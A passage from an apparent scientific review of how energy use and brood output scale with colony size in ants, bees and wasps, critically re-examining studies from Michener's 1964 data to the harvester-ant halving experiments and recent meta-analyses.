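Across 54 colonies, carbon dioxide output rose in almost exact proportion to colony weight, with an exponent of 0.996, so a gram of a large colony used about as much energy as a gram of a small one. The researchers also lifted some of the chambers 10 cm and dropped them on the table. This made the ants of most species run faster, but the exponent hardly changed, at 1.02.

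Shik's explanation predicts this result for this sample, though Mason and colleagues present it as a contradiction of Hou and colleagues. Single workers had an exponent of 0.76, close to Kleiber's rule, and worker weight was almost unrelated to colony weight (a correlation of 0.13). With x near zero, the colony exponent should be near 1. Worker size still mattered, as a colony of 10 mg workers used about 40% less energy than one of the same total weight with 1 mg workers.

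Colonies whose ants run more body lengths per second use more energy, even after allowing for worker size. Of two colonies of the same weight, one whose ants run five body lengths per second faster uses nearly three times as much energy. If the lighter colonies in a sample happen to belong to faster species, the sample will show an exponent below 1 even if colony size itself saves no energy.

The exponent of 1 is also less certain than its standard error of 0.074 suggests. That error gives a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 1.14, which excludes Kleiber's 0.75, but it was calculated by treating colonies of the same species as independent, and even fragments of a single colony in the three species with the largest colonies. When Mason and colleagues used one average for each of the 15 species, the exponent was 0.87 with a standard error of 0.155. This gives a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 1.20,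 which includes both 0.75 and 1.

### No single exponent for ants

Pequeno and Glazier later combined measurements of 51 ant species, including those of Mason and colleagues. Average colony mass ranged from 0.0002 g in *Strumigenys brevicornis* to 57 g in *Pachycondyla villosa*. Their analysis accounted for relationships between species and differences between studies and sites. The exponent depended on the ants' diet and on whether their workers vary in size or shape.

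| Species | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly plant-feeding | 0.69 | 0.58–0.79 |
| Mostly predatory | 0.81 | 0.74–0.89 |
| One form of worker | 0.75 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Workers of different forms | 0.89 | 0.79–1.00 |

The two pairs of rows divide the same 51 species in different ways. The differences between the exponents matter, because a colony ten times heavier uses 4.9 times as much energy at an exponent of 0.69 and 7.8 times as much at 0.89.

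This is the best evidence so far that ant species with heavier colonies generally use less energy per gram. For most ants, energy use is therefore unlikely to grow in proportion to colony mass, though the interval for the exponent in species with varied workers just reaches 1. The evidence also counts against Hou and colleagues' proposal that a single exponent fits all colonies. Pequeno and Glazier suggest that predators have to search larger areas as their colonies grow, which would raise their energy use, but they had no measurements of those areas.

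Worker size is probably only part of the explanation. By Shik's formula, worker size alone would give an exponent of 0.75 only if heavier colonies had no more workers than light ones. Species with several forms of worker also had the highest exponent, when they might be expected to have the lowest if large-bodied workers were the main reason heavier colonies use less energy per gram. Pequeno and Glazier think that keeping specialised workers may instead use extra energy and make up for it by bringing in more food. In that case, division of labour could make a colony more productive while also increasing its energy use.

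Most of these measurements come from colonies of no more than a few hundred ants, because larger ones don't fit in the chambers. Some ant colonies have hundreds of millions of members, and nobody knows whether the same exponents hold at that size. Researchers can remove the differences between species, including worker size, by splitting one colony in half and measuring each half.

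## Harvester ant colonies measured and cut in half, 2010 to 2023

Biologists at Arizona State University first compared intact colonies of different sizes in the California seed-harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex californicus*. Waters, Holbrook, Fewell and Harrison published the comparison in 2010, and Waters (2012), in *Metabolic and behavioral integration in social insect colonies*, lists the data for every colony. The group later removed half the ants from each of 12 other colonies to see whether the remaining ants would use more energy.

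### Thirteen colonies of the same age

The researchers collected newly mated queens in San Diego County in July 2007 and put three in each nest, because queens of this population often start colonies together. Each colony lived in a plastic box with a brood chamber, a foraging area, and more seeds and crickets than the ants could eat. After ten months the 13 colonies ranged from 95 to 659 ants, counting queens, larvae and pupae, and weighed between 0.31 and 2.22 g.

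To measure energy use, the researchers put the whole box in an airtight chamber, passed air through it for one or two days and recorded the carbon dioxide that came out. Meanwhile the ants could forage and tend their brood as usual. The researchers then removed, counted and weighed the ants, and measured the carbon dioxide given off by the seeds and debris in the empty nest so that they could subtract it.

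Energy use rose with colony mass with an exponent of 0.75 ± 0.09 (95% interval about 0.54 to 0.95). At that exponent, a colony seven times heavier uses 4.3 times as much energy, or nearly 40% less per gram. This matches Kleiber's rule, but the scatter was large. The two lightest colonies weighed almost the same, yet one used 1.8 times as much energy as the other. That is more than the 1.6-fold difference in energy use per gram that the fitted trend gives between the lightest colony and the heaviest.

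### Adding up the ants

Waters compared the result with an additive model, which treats a colony as a pile of separate ants:

colony's energy use = a × (N_q·m_q^b + N_w·m_w^b + N_l·m_l^b + N_p·m_p^b)

Each N is the number of queens, workers, larvae or pupae in the colony, and each m is their average mass. The constants a and b describe how one ant's energy use depends on its mass. Waters tried three sets of constants, one based on a related harvester ant, one on arthropods in general, and one on estimates for this species and its brood. These gave predicted exponents between 0.98 and 1.00 for whole colonies.

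The model predicts an exponent near 1 because large and small colonies had much the same makeup. Workers averaged 3.2 mg regardless of colony size, and larvae and pupae made up a similar share of the mass. Only the queens' share differed, from 11.5% of the lightest colony's mass to 0.6% of one of the heaviest. A 12 mg queen probably uses less energy per gram than a worker, so this difference should have made small colonies use slightly less energy per gram, but they used more. Shik's explanation for the pattern across species, that heavier colonies have heavier workers, therefore doesn't apply to these colonies.

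The researchers also took workers out of three colonies and measured their energy use in 20 groups of 1 to 225. The exponent was 1.01 ± 0.03, so a worker in a large group used as much energy as one in a small group. Crowding had no detectable effect either, although the number of ants per square centimetre varied 60-fold. Whatever lowers energy use in large colonies seems to require a functioning colony.

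The worker groups are a poor baseline, however. By Waters's figures, the group of 225 used about twice as much energy per gram as a whole colony of the same weight would have. Waters notes that ants removed from their colony often search ceaselessly for a way back. If every ant is searching, each uses energy at a similar rate whatever the size of its group, and the exponent will be close to 1. Measurements of such groups can't show how much energy the same workers would save by resting at home.

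### Growth divided by age

The 2010 comparison also included a claim that larger colonies grew in proportion to their size and had more than three times the growth efficiency (energy stored in new tissue divided by energy used) of smaller ones. If correct, this would be direct evidence that large colonies get more growth from the energy they use.

But the researchers calculated growth by dividing each colony's mass by its age, and all the colonies were ten months old:

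growth = M / age = constant × M

The exponent for growth is therefore 1 by construction. Dividing growth by energy use, which varies as M^0.75, gives an efficiency that varies as M^0.25. Efficiency rises only because energy use per gram falls, so the rise adds no information about growth.

The tripling comes from comparing the two most extreme colonies. Along the fitted trend, efficiency rises only 1.6-fold from the lightest colony to the heaviest. The colony with the highest calculated efficiency was also rearing very little brood compared with another colony of similar weight when the researchers measured it.

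| | Colony 7 | Colony 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1.72 g | 1.80 g |
| Workers | 413 | 503 |
| Larvae and pupae | 181 | 36 |
| Energy use per gram | 1,496 µW | 693 µW |
| Growth efficiency, relative to colony 7 | 1 | 2.2 |

The calculation counts colony 8's growth over ten months but uses its rate of energy use from only the last day or two. That rate was probably low partly because the colony had few larvae to feed. The calculation also leaves out the workers that had died. Waters calls the evidence for higher efficiency preliminary, since the group had not compared egg-laying or worker survival between colonies.

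Comparing colonies of about the same age creates another difficulty, because the large ones are those that grew fastest. Ants in some colonies may have needed less energy for upkeep, which left more food for growth. Large colonies would then use less energy per gram even if size itself had no effect.

### Twelve colonies cut in half

*Differentiating causality and correlation in allometric scaling* (2017) reports the experiment the group designed to settle this. Unlike a mouse, an ant colony survives being cut in half, so researchers can measure what is left.

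The 12 colonies came from queens collected in July 2011 and were about a year old. They had 70 to 400 workers each and weighed 1.1 g on average. The researchers measured each colony intact, then removed half its workers, half its larvae and half its pupae, but no queens. The remaining ants had five days to recover and another day to get used to the chamber. The researchers measured them again in the same nest a week after the first measurement.

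If energy use varies as M^b, halving a colony should multiply its energy use per gram by

(1/2)^(b−1) = 2^(1−b)

which is 1.19 for b = 0.75 and exactly 1 for b = 1. The measured increase averaged 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.35, and nine of the 12 colonies showed an increase. A halved colony therefore used about 60% as much energy in total as it had before.

Waters describes the match with the prediction as almost perfect, but the interval is wide and corresponds to exponents from about 0.57 to 0.90. The experiment is good evidence that the exponent is below 1 but weak evidence that it is 0.75. Other estimates from the same research also vary.

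| Ants measured | Exponent for energy use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 intact colonies (published 2010) | 0.75 | 0.54–0.95 |
| 20 groups of workers without queen or brood | 1.01 | 0.94–1.08 |
| 12 intact colonies (2012) | 0.87 | 0.62–1.12 |
| The same 12 after halving | 0.75 | 0.51–0.98 |
| All 24 measurements from 2012 | 0.79 | 0.66–0.92 |

The 12 intact colonies alone would not have shown that large colonies use less energy per gram. Even when Waters measured the same six colonies twice, about a week apart, the exponent changed from 0.53 to 0.76.

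Halving a colony is nevertheless a much better test than comparing colonies, because the queens, the ants' genes, the nest and the colony's history stay the same. If some colonies were large only because their ants needed little energy, removing half the ants would have left energy use per gram unchanged. Experiments on sea squirts and bryozoans, marine animals that live in colonies of joined individuals, had already found that making a colony smaller raises its energy use per gram. Harvester ants have no shared tissue or blood vessels that could explain such a rise.

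Removing the ants might have raised energy use simply by disturbing them. To check this, the researchers took the six colonies that had reacted most strongly to the halving, removed half the ants, put them back a day later and measured the colonies again after the usual rest. Energy use per gram did not change significantly, but with only six colonies, the test they used can reach significance only if all of them change in the same direction.

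The nest box stayed the same size, so halving a colony also gave each ant twice as much room. The extra room probably didn't cause the increase, because in another ant, *Temnothorax rugatulus*, energy use per gram goes up with crowding.

A bigger problem is that colonies had 2.4 queens on average, and removing half the workers doubled the number of queens per worker. If the queens kept laying at the same rate, each remaining nurse soon had twice as many new eggs to look after. The experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer nestmates from the effect of having more eggs per worker, and neither can Porter and Tschinkel's work on fire ants. Removing half the queens as well would separate the two effects.

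### What walking speed failed to explain

The obvious explanation was that ants in large colonies move less. In 2010 the researchers had filmed eight colonies and tracked more than 1,200 ants for a minute each. In the larger colonies, a few ants did most of the moving and many hardly moved.

Waters then worked out how much energy this could save. An ant running at top speed uses about six times as much energy as a resting one, but running would have to raise an ant's energy use 25-fold for the differences in speed to produce an exponent of 0.75. Movement could therefore account for only part of the effect.

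The halving experiment weakened the explanation further. Among intact colonies, median walking speed again fell as colony size increased. But when the researchers halved colonies, the remaining ants did not walk significantly faster, even though they used about a fifth more energy per gram. The films lasted only 30 seconds, while the energy measurements averaged nearly six hours, so the researchers could have missed a modest change in activity. Ants can also work without walking, for example by feeding or cleaning larvae.

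Energy use per gram also depends on factors other than colony size. The colonies measured in 2012 used about three times as much energy per gram as those in the 2010 paper, although they had similar numbers of queens and similar proportions of workers and larvae. Their ants walked faster, averaging 1 to 4 mm per second compared with 0.3 to 1 mm per second in the 2010 colonies. With an exponent of 0.75, a colony would have to be 1/81 the size of another to use three times as much energy per gram.

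### Contacts between ants

Ants learn about the state of their colony partly by touching one another with their antennae. Toth, Fewell and Waters (2023), in *Scaling of ant colony interaction networks*, asked whether these contacts could explain the extra energy use. They went frame by frame through the 30-second films of five colonies, taken before and after each colony was halved, and recorded which ants touched which.

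Each ant made about 2.4 contacts a minute, and halving the colony did not change this significantly. But network density, the number of links between ants divided by the number possible, rose from 0.02 to 0.05. Closeness, a measure of how few steps separate an ant from the others, also rose. Both were higher in colonies that used more energy per gram. Toth and colleagues suggest that ants in large colonies are more insulated from one another, react to fewer passing signals and so save energy.

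The change in density is mostly arithmetic. If each of N ants makes c contacts with different nestmates, there are c·N contacts out of N(N − 1) possible ones, so

density = c / (N − 1)

With 1.2 contacts per ant, density is 0.012 among 100 ants and 0.024 among 50, even though the ants behave the same way. Allowing for rounding, the observed rise from 0.02 to 0.05 is compatible with a doubling. Closeness also falls with group size, because it is calculated from an ant's summed distances to all the others. Anything that depends on group size will also correlate with energy use per gram in these colonies, so the correlation is weak evidence that contacts affect energy use.

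The steady number of contacts per ant is the more informative result. When Toth and colleagues simulated ants walking at random in a box of fixed size, contacts per ant rose steeply as they added more ants. Real ants often passed or stood beside a nestmate without touching her. If an ant receives as many contacts in a large colony as in a small one, the number of contacts can't explain why she uses less energy in the large one.

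*Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating mass behaviors* used 16 of the films, eight of intact colonies and eight of halved ones. It measured the average number of pairs of ants within 6 mm of each other at any moment. That number grew as N^1.47, so contacts per ant rose with colony size. The paper reports a similar rise for antennal contacts, which contradicts Toth and colleagues even though the two analyses share some of the films.

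The study's explanation is that an active ant who meets another active ant tends to stop. Let k be the average number of contacts per ant and A the number of active ants. Meetings in which both ants are active then occur in proportion to k·A²/N. If resting ants start moving again at a rate proportional to N, the two processes balance when

k·A² / N = q·N, so A = N × √(q / k)

where q is a constant. Since k grows as N^0.47, the number of active ants should grow as N^0.77, and the films roughly agree. Combining this with a fitted formula for the energy used by active and inactive ants gives an exponent of 0.80 for the colony's energy use.

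The formula for energy use was fitted to the same colonies, which makes the agreement less convincing. It is also puzzling that the average distance walked per ant did not depend on colony size. According to the model, if a colony is ten times larger, its share of active ants is only 59% as large, so each active ant must walk about 1.7 times as far. The energy used in walking rises roughly in proportion to speed, so the larger colony would save little on walking itself. It would save energy only if being active uses extra energy regardless of the ant's speed.

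### Reserves, specialists and brood

One of Waters's explanations is that the need for work grows more slowly than the number of workers, so a growing share of ants waits in reserve. This fits the energy data and the many slow ants in large colonies. It fits the halving experiment less well if waiting in reserve means standing still, because the ants left behind did not become more mobile. It would fit if the remaining ants spent more time on brood or on processing food.

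Division of labour has less support as the immediate cause. In *Scaling of energetics and division of labor in harvester ants*, Harrison, Waters and colleagues report that larger intact colonies have more division of labour, but that changing colony size in experiments did not alter it. The same kind of change did alter energy use per gram. Division of labour may still help large colonies in the long run, but it can hardly explain an increase in energy use that appeared within a week while division of labour stayed the same.

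The amount of brood doesn't provide a simple answer either. The researchers removed the same share of brood as of workers, so each remaining worker had as many larvae and pupae as before. But the workers' access to the larvae may have changed. Workers pile larvae together and reach them mainly from the edge, and after the halving there was about 1.5 times as much edge per larva. Waters suggests that easier contact with hungry larvae made the workers do more. Most of the increase in edge per larva is again due to geometry, since halving a flat, round pile gives each larva 1.41 times as much edge. But here the geometry could affect the ants' behavior, because an ant at the edge of a smaller pile can reach a larger share of the larvae.

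*An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals*, written by participants in a 2022 symposium, lists cooperation and division of labour among several possible reasons why larger animals and groups use less energy for their mass. The participants left open whether there is one cause or many.

Several causes seem more likely for social insects. Honey bees in winter use less energy per gram in larger clusters because a smaller share of the cluster is exposed to the cold. In the ant *Pheidole dentata*, whole colonies have an exponent of 0.78, probably because larger colonies have a greater share of big workers. Neither explanation applies to harvester ant colonies with workers of one size in a warm laboratory.

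### Other ants

Ko, Komilian and colleagues (2022), in *Metabolic scaling of fire ants (Solenopsis invicta) engaged in collective behaviors*, measured the metabolic rates of groups of 20 to 2,000 fire ant workers. The metabolic scaling exponents were between 0.95 and 1.04 at three temperatures, similar to those for harvester ants removed from their colonies. The exponents were also close to 1 when the fire ants had built a tower together.

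Only ants that had just formed a floating raft differed. Their exponent was 0.80 between 15 and 30 minutes after the start, and it rose to 0.91 in the next 15 minutes, which was not clearly different from 1. Ko and colleagues think that small rafts are harder to hold together at first, so the ants in them have to work harder. Cooperation alone therefore doesn't lower the energy used per ant in larger groups. None of these groups included a queen or brood, so these results don't show how whole fire ant colonies behave.

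Mason and colleagues found an exponent of almost exactly 1 across 54 colonies. This looks like stronger contrary evidence because most of the colonies had brood, but they came from 15 species, and differences between species can hide a trend within each one. Only 29 of the 56 colonies listed had a queen, and some were fragments of larger colonies. If energy savings depend on an intact colony with a queen, this sample would tend to miss them.

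Their data count against two simple explanations for differences between species. Neither the share of brood nor the share of active workers helped predict a colony's energy use once they had allowed for colony weight, worker size and running speed. However, in most colonies fewer than 10% of the workers were active at any one time, so activity varied little and could not have explained much.

*Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* compares individual resting workers from several species and finds no significant relationship between colony size and a worker's energy use per gram. Workers from species with large colonies are apparently not built to use less energy per gram. This fits the halving experiment, in which the same ants changed their energy use within a week.

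### Saving energy or doing less

Lower energy use per gram could mean that large colonies do the same work with less energy, or that their workers do less work. Measuring energy use alone can't show which.

In the halving experiment, energy use per gram rose by 21%. If each remaining worker also reared 21% more brood, the colony produced as much brood per unit of energy as before, and workers in the larger colony had been doing less. If each worker reared the same amount, the halved colony produced 17% less brood per unit of energy, and the larger colony had used energy more efficiently. The researchers did not measure how much brood the colonies reared during that week. Nearly two months later the colonies had more larvae than before, which would fit the first possibility, but the difference was not statistically significant.

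The data from the 13 colonies from 2010 slightly support the opposite conclusion. Waters's counts give 0.19 larvae and pupae per worker in the four lightest colonies and 0.20 in the four heaviest. The heaviest four thus supported as much brood per worker while using about 40% less energy per gram, which agrees with Fewell and Harrison's conclusion about social insects in general.

A count of brood on one day doesn't measure how fast the colony produces it, though. If larvae take 50 days to develop in a large colony and 30 in a small one, the large colony produces 40% fewer new workers per day from the same number of larvae. Individual colonies also ranged from 0.05 to 0.45 larvae and pupae per worker, a spread much larger than the difference between the averages for large and small colonies.

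## The re-examination of Michener's evidence, 2022 to 2026

Michener's 1964 case rested mostly on single counts of brood, which are also the only evidence available for the harvester ants. Jeanne and colleagues re-examined each of his data sets to see whether anything besides colony size could have lowered the count in the larger colonies. They then collected the better studies published since and calculated how output changes with colony size in each.

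### What the 1964 data left out

The most common fault was mixing colonies of different ages. Older colonies also feed adult males and gynes, which brood counts leave out. In Jeanne and colleagues' invented example, an older colony has 200 workers, 350 brood and 50 idle adults, while a younger one has 50 workers and 100 brood. Both feed two dependants per worker, but counting only brood gives 1.75 per worker for the older colony and 2.0 for the younger. In some sweat bees and wasps, gynes also look like workers. If an observer mistakes 25 of the idle adults for workers, the older colony's figure falls to 1.56 (350 brood divided by 225).

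Michener's data on swarm-founding wasps probably had this problem. Several of the larger *Polybia* nests from Guyana held adult males, and some of the big colonies may have cut back on brood because they were about to send out a swarm. Counting eggs, which Michener thought the safest measure, made the problem worse. About half of a founding *Polybia* swarm dies in the month before its first new workers emerge, but the number of eggs in the nest stays roughly level once the earliest ones start to hatch. A nest with 150 adults and 300 eggs has two eggs per adult, and when only 100 adults are left it has three. Two counts of the same colony would therefore be enough to produce Michener's curve.

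The data on the sweat bee *Augochloropsis sparsilis* had a similar problem. Michener dug up its nests over more than four months, and during that time founding females probably died while their cells filled with young. Nests of *Ruizantheda divaricata* from the same part of Brazil, all dug up within one month, showed no trend, though there were only nine.

Uncounted workers also distort the figures. Collectors often took the Guyana nests by day, when foragers were out, and many wasps escaped. Failing to count three wasps raises the apparent output per head by 43% in a nest of ten, but by only 3% in a nest of 100.

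For honey bees, the count of sealed brood left out much of what a large hive produces, including males and honey. Farrar cut the heads off the drone (male) brood at each census, so some of his colonies were already rearing males, which strong colonies start doing earlier in spring than weak ones. In Farrar's later work, colonies of 60,000 bees stored 1.54 times as much honey per bee as colonies of 15,000, the reverse of Michener's pattern.

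Michael Brian himself improved on the ant experiment in which every group had 50 larvae. In 1956 he gave groups of 3 to 160 *Myrmica* workers one larva per worker, and after ten days group size had no significant effect on the larvae's growth. In another trial, which also kept the number of larvae per worker equal, larvae gained 0.74 mg in a week in a single group of 30 workers and 1.23 mg in ten groups of three. Brian suspected that his artificial nests had let the ants heap up their larvae, which the low ceilings of natural chambers would prevent.

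Michener also did not test whether the declines were statistically significant. Jeanne and colleagues found no significant trend in the pooled plot of eleven wasp species, or in Brian's 12 colonies that had survived the winter. They conclude that none of the 14 data sets is compelling evidence of falling efficiency, but acknowledge that this does not show efficiency stayed the same. Nobody can now work out how much of the drop in Farrar's hives came from drones and honey, and how much from bees achieving less.

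### Weighing the brood

Even among colonies of the same age, counting brood instead of weighing it understates the output of large colonies relative to that of small ones. Jeanne and colleagues found 28 data sets, from 18 species, that gave both the number and the weight of the brood. The scaling exponent was higher for weight than for number in 26 of them, and on average the exponent for weight was closer to 1.

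A 1971 study of the yellowjacket *Vespula vulgaris* by Spradbery shows how this happens. Jeanne and colleagues fitted straight lines to its 27 English nests, where N is the number of workers:

eggs per worker = 0.7 − 0.000134 × N

pupae per worker = 1.249 − 0.000058 × N

By these lines, a colony of 1,000 workers has 0.57 eggs per worker and a colony of 3,000 has 0.30. Pupae per worker drop only from 1.19 to 1.08, and that slope is not significant. Spradbery added eggs, larvae and pupae together and concluded that large colonies were much less productive. When Jeanne and colleagues used the weight of the pupae instead, the exponent was slightly above 1.

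Weight is the better measure of what a colony has achieved so far. But pupae come from eggs laid weeks earlier, so if a queen's egg-laying has recently failed to keep pace with her growing workforce, the shortage will appear first among the eggs. The drop in eggs per worker could therefore be an early sign of a real decline.

### The new tally

Jeanne and colleagues next looked for studies that avoided these faults. They required at least seven colonies of one species at the same stage, and they excluded failed colonies and experiments they judged too unnatural. They found 90 studies with 215 data sets on 80 species.

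| Insects | Data sets | Output per head falls | No significant trend | Output per head rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweat bees and a related family | 40 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Twig-nesting bees | 46 | 7 | 28 | 11 |
| Bumble bees | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Honey bee | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Yellowjackets | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Paper wasps and other independent founders | 59 | 33 | 23 | 3 |
| Swarm-founding wasps | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
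| Ants | 45 | 12 | 27 | 6 |

A small sample can hide a real trend, so the balance between falls and rises is more informative than the middle column. The groups with large colonies (honey bees, bumble bees, yellowjackets, swarm-founding wasps and ants) have 16 falls and 12 rises. The groups with small colonies have 56 falls and 18 rises, with 33 of the falls in paper wasps and their relatives.

The tally also gives a reason to doubt that size is irrelevant in large colonies. If size never affected output per worker, about one test in 20 would be significant by chance, or three or four of the 70 in these groups, but 28 were. Some of the data sets describe the same colonies measured in different ways, so there are fewer than 70 independent results, but the excess is too large to ignore. Output per worker probably falls with colony size in some of these species and rises in others.

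### Two meta-analyses

A tally gives a study of eight nests as much weight as a study of 450, so Jeanne and colleagues also carried out two meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the precise ones. They accounted for the fact that some results came from the same study and that related species tend to resemble one another.

One meta-analysis estimated the scaling exponent from 109 data sets on 49 species. The average was 0.95, and its 95% interval included 1. For the 66 data sets from groups with large colonies, the average was 0.99, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.10.

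The other paper compared lone females with groups in 54 data sets on 24 species, all with very small colonies. Output per female tended to be lower in groups, but the overall difference was not significant. The difference was significant in paper wasps but not in sweat bees, where output per female also tended to be lower in groups.

The exponents for large-colony groups translate into output per worker as follows:

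| Exponent | Colony 10 times larger | Colony 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 (bottom of the interval) | 78% | 60% |
| 0.99 (average) | 98% | 95% |
| 1.10 (top of the interval) | 126% | 158% |

A steep decline is therefore not the general rule in these insects. The exponent of about 0.71 from the laboratory fire ants lies far outside the interval. The data fit no change on average well, but the interval still allows anything from a 22% loss to a 26% gain in output per worker for each tenfold increase in colony size, and either extreme would matter to natural selection.

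The interval also describes the average exponent across species, not the range in which any one species should fall. If half of all species had an exponent of 0.8 and half had 1.2, a large enough sample would give a very narrow interval around the average of 1, although no species had that exponent. Jeanne and colleagues found far more variation among data sets than chance would produce. Some of it must come from differences in method and some from real differences between species and habitats.

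An average exponent near 1 also suggests that large colonies do not save energy just by slowing down. If output grows as N^0.99 and energy use as N^0.79, the exponent from the harvester ant colonies of 2012, a colony ten times larger gets about 1.6 times as much output from each unit of energy. This is only a rough indication, because the two exponents come from different insects.

### Biases that remain

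Leaving out failed colonies probably biases these results towards Michener's conclusion, as it may have biased his own data. Jeanne and colleagues suspect that failure is related to efficiency, but their rules for choosing studies assume that efficiency plays little or no part in it.

The choice of whether to count empty nests matters most for bees, because many nests with a single female contain no brood. In some data sets these made up more than half of the nests. Jeanne and colleagues treated them as failures, probably caused by ant raids, and excluded them from the analysis. When they put the empty nests back, the estimate for sweat bees became less negative and the one for twig-nesting bees turned positive, though both were very imprecise.

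An opposite bias, which gets less attention, would make size look more beneficial than it is and could hide a real decline in output per worker as colonies grow. In most of these studies, researchers did not assign colony sizes. A colony beside a rich patch of flowers may grow large and also rear more brood per worker because food is close. Better queens could have the same effect.

Few of the studies set out to measure efficiency, and many recorded only part of what a colony produced. Among the large-colony groups, data sets with partial measures had an exponent about 0.20 lower than those with complete ones. The difference was not significant (p = 0.14), but its direction is consistent with Jeanne and colleagues' argument. They say that nobody has yet fully tested Michener's hypothesis.

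### Where the decline is real

The best evidence for Michener's pattern comes from paper wasps and their relatives, whose females often start nests together. Jeanne and colleagues argue that these groups are not a fair test, because the females compete to be the egg-layer, unlike a queen and her workers. A high-ranking helper who may inherit the nest has reason to save her strength, which may be why females work less in larger groups.

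This may well explain the decline in output per worker, but the decline still exists. A paper wasp in spring, unlike a honey bee worker, can nest alone, so Michener's paradox still applies to her. Something else, such as better survival in groups, has to explain why she joins a group.

Di Pietro and colleagues offer one that depends on timing. In their experiment on *Polistes gallicus*, early helpers reared more helpers, although output per worker looked constant. In their model of this effect, W is the number of workers and p is the share of young females that stay to help:

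dW/dt = b·p·(W + 1) − μ·W

The 1 stands for the foundress. Each wasp adds b = 0.094 young a day, and workers die at a rate of μ = 0.052 a day. The colony switches to rearing reproductives after about 69 days. By then the equation gives about 3 workers if half the females stay, 10 if three quarters stay and 38 if all stay. Doubling the share that stays from half to all multiplies the workforce by about 14, although each wasp is no more productive in the larger colony.

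Helping can therefore spread even if a helper rears no more young than a lone mother would. This advantage depends on the model's assumption that a female who leaves early has to survive until the end of the season before she can pass on her genes. If she could start her own nest the same summer, its growth would compound too, and she would gain less by staying.

Di Pietro and colleagues cite *Polistes chinensis* and *P. snelleni* as other paper wasps in which total output over a whole season rises in a straight line with the number of workers. Jeanne and colleagues scored *P. chinensis*, and one of three populations of *P. snelleni*, as showing a decline in output per worker. Both could be right, because the total includes the foundress's contribution, which is spread over more workers as the colony grows. Output per worker can therefore fall even if the total rises in a straight line.

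Who counts as a helper also matters in the sweat bee *Halictus scabiosae*, in which an extra helper seemed to add less to output in larger nests. Di Pietro and colleagues reanalysed the data, counting the mother as a helper and including failed nests, and found that output per female looked constant or rising with nest size. Their measure was the output a female could expect given the risk of nest failure, so output per female could still decline with size among surviving nests.

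### Bumble bees disagree

Webb's season-long records are still the strongest evidence that output per worker can rise with colony size. As in *Bombus pensylvanicus*, the species Michener used, reproductives per worker rose significantly with the number of workers in Webb's 21 colonies of *B. griseocollis*. The trend was also positive in his 14 colonies of *B. auricomus*, but not significant.

Two later studies of other species gave different results. In 1980 Owen and co-workers reported that output per worker fell as colony size increased in 32 Canadian colonies of *B. terricola*, whether the reproductives were measured by number or by weight. In 1992 Müller and Schmid-Hempel published data on 20 Swiss colonies of *B. lucorum* that show no significant trend.

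The species may differ, but Jeanne and colleagues think differences in method are a more likely explanation, since all three of Webb's species behaved alike. Owen suggested that Webb had missed some males that emerged early in the season. If small colonies produce more of these males, Webb's figures understate the output of small colonies. Owen's colonies started in the laboratory, where queens too weak to found a nest in the wild may have survived and reared a few young. No measurements support either suggestion. Webb also counted males and gynes without weighing them, and his best colonies may have had access to the best flowers. The rise in his samples is probably real, but it is poor evidence for a rule about bumble bees.

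### Ants in acorns and twigs

Before 2022, the only other large test across several species had supported Michener. Kramer, Scharf and Foitzik (2014), in *The role of per-capita productivity in the evolution of small colony sizes*, studied eight ant species that live in small natural cavities. Productivity per worker declined with colony size in six of the eight, even though their colonies are so small that one might not expect them to reach the size at which productivity drops.

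Kramer and colleagues suspected that a shortage of food or nest space caused the decline in output per worker. These ants forage singly, so a bigger colony has to send its foragers farther. In one species, colonies that spread over several nests at once avoided some of the decline, which suggests that the supply of food near the nest limited output.

Jeanne and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from 11 of the 12 data sets, excluding queenless colonies. The exponent rose in nine of them, and by 0.098 on average across all 11, which raises the estimated output per worker in a colony ten times larger by 25%. Only three data sets, from two species, still showed a significant decline in output per worker, while one showed a rise and seven showed no trend.

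Removing these colonies is reasonable, because losing a queen changes how workers behave and what they can rear. Their removal also shows how much one decision about the sample can affect the result. In species whose colonies use several nests, a nest without a queen may belong to a colony whose queen lives in a nearby acorn, in which case neither analysis uses the right colony size.

Rolski, Gruszka and colleagues (2024) have since done a laboratory experiment on one of the species, *Temnothorax crassispinus*, reported in *Sexual Offspring Production by Acorn Ant Temnothorax crassispinus Colonies*. They collected ants in acorns near Opole in Poland and moved them into artificial nests of three volumes. They mainly wanted to know whether nest space affects the production of males and gynes, and found no sign that it does. For three months they kept 39 colonies, each with one queen and 27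 to 204 workers. They added up the new workers, males and gynes, counting each gyne as 3.02 workers because of her weight, and divided the total by the number of workers at the start.

| Nest | Colonies | Correlation of colony size with output per worker | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | −0.52 | 0.19 |
| Medium | 16 | −0.44 | 0.089 |
| Large | 15 | −0.36 | 0.18 |

Rolski and colleagues report no correlation, but say their samples were too small for much confidence. With 8 to 16 colonies per group, they had at best a 58% chance of detecting a fairly strong correlation. However, all three correlations are negative, and pooling them by the usual method gives about −0.42, with a p-value near 0.01. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a decline than against one.

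The cause may still be something other than the ants working less well. The average colony reared more new workers than it had started with, and these soon began to help. Dividing by the starting number therefore overstates output per worker most in the colonies that grew fastest. Every colony also had a single queen, so the larger ones may have been short of eggs, as in the fire ant experiment. Longer foraging trips can't be the reason, because the ants lived in dishes 10 cm across.

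### Honey bees and the cost of keeping warm

A beekeeper can set the size of a honey bee colony in advance by shaking the chosen number of bees into an empty hive. In 1986 Harbo set up colonies of 2,300 to 35,000 bees in Louisiana. Brood per bee was highest in colonies of 4,500, and honey per bee was highest in the two largest sizes. When Harbo combined brood, honey and the food the bees had eaten, the total per bee rose with colony size up to 9,000 bees and then stayed level up to 35,000. A single exponent fitted to all the colonies would show a rise but not the levelling off.

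Rangel and Seeley (2012) started 12 colonies with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 bees each and recorded nearly everything the bees produced. After about three weeks, larger colonies had built less worker comb per bee but more drone comb. Brood, stored food and deaths, all measured per bee, showed no significant trend. With only four colonies of each size, the study could have missed a moderate trend. But the two kinds of comb gave opposite results, so measuring only one of them could easily have been misleading.

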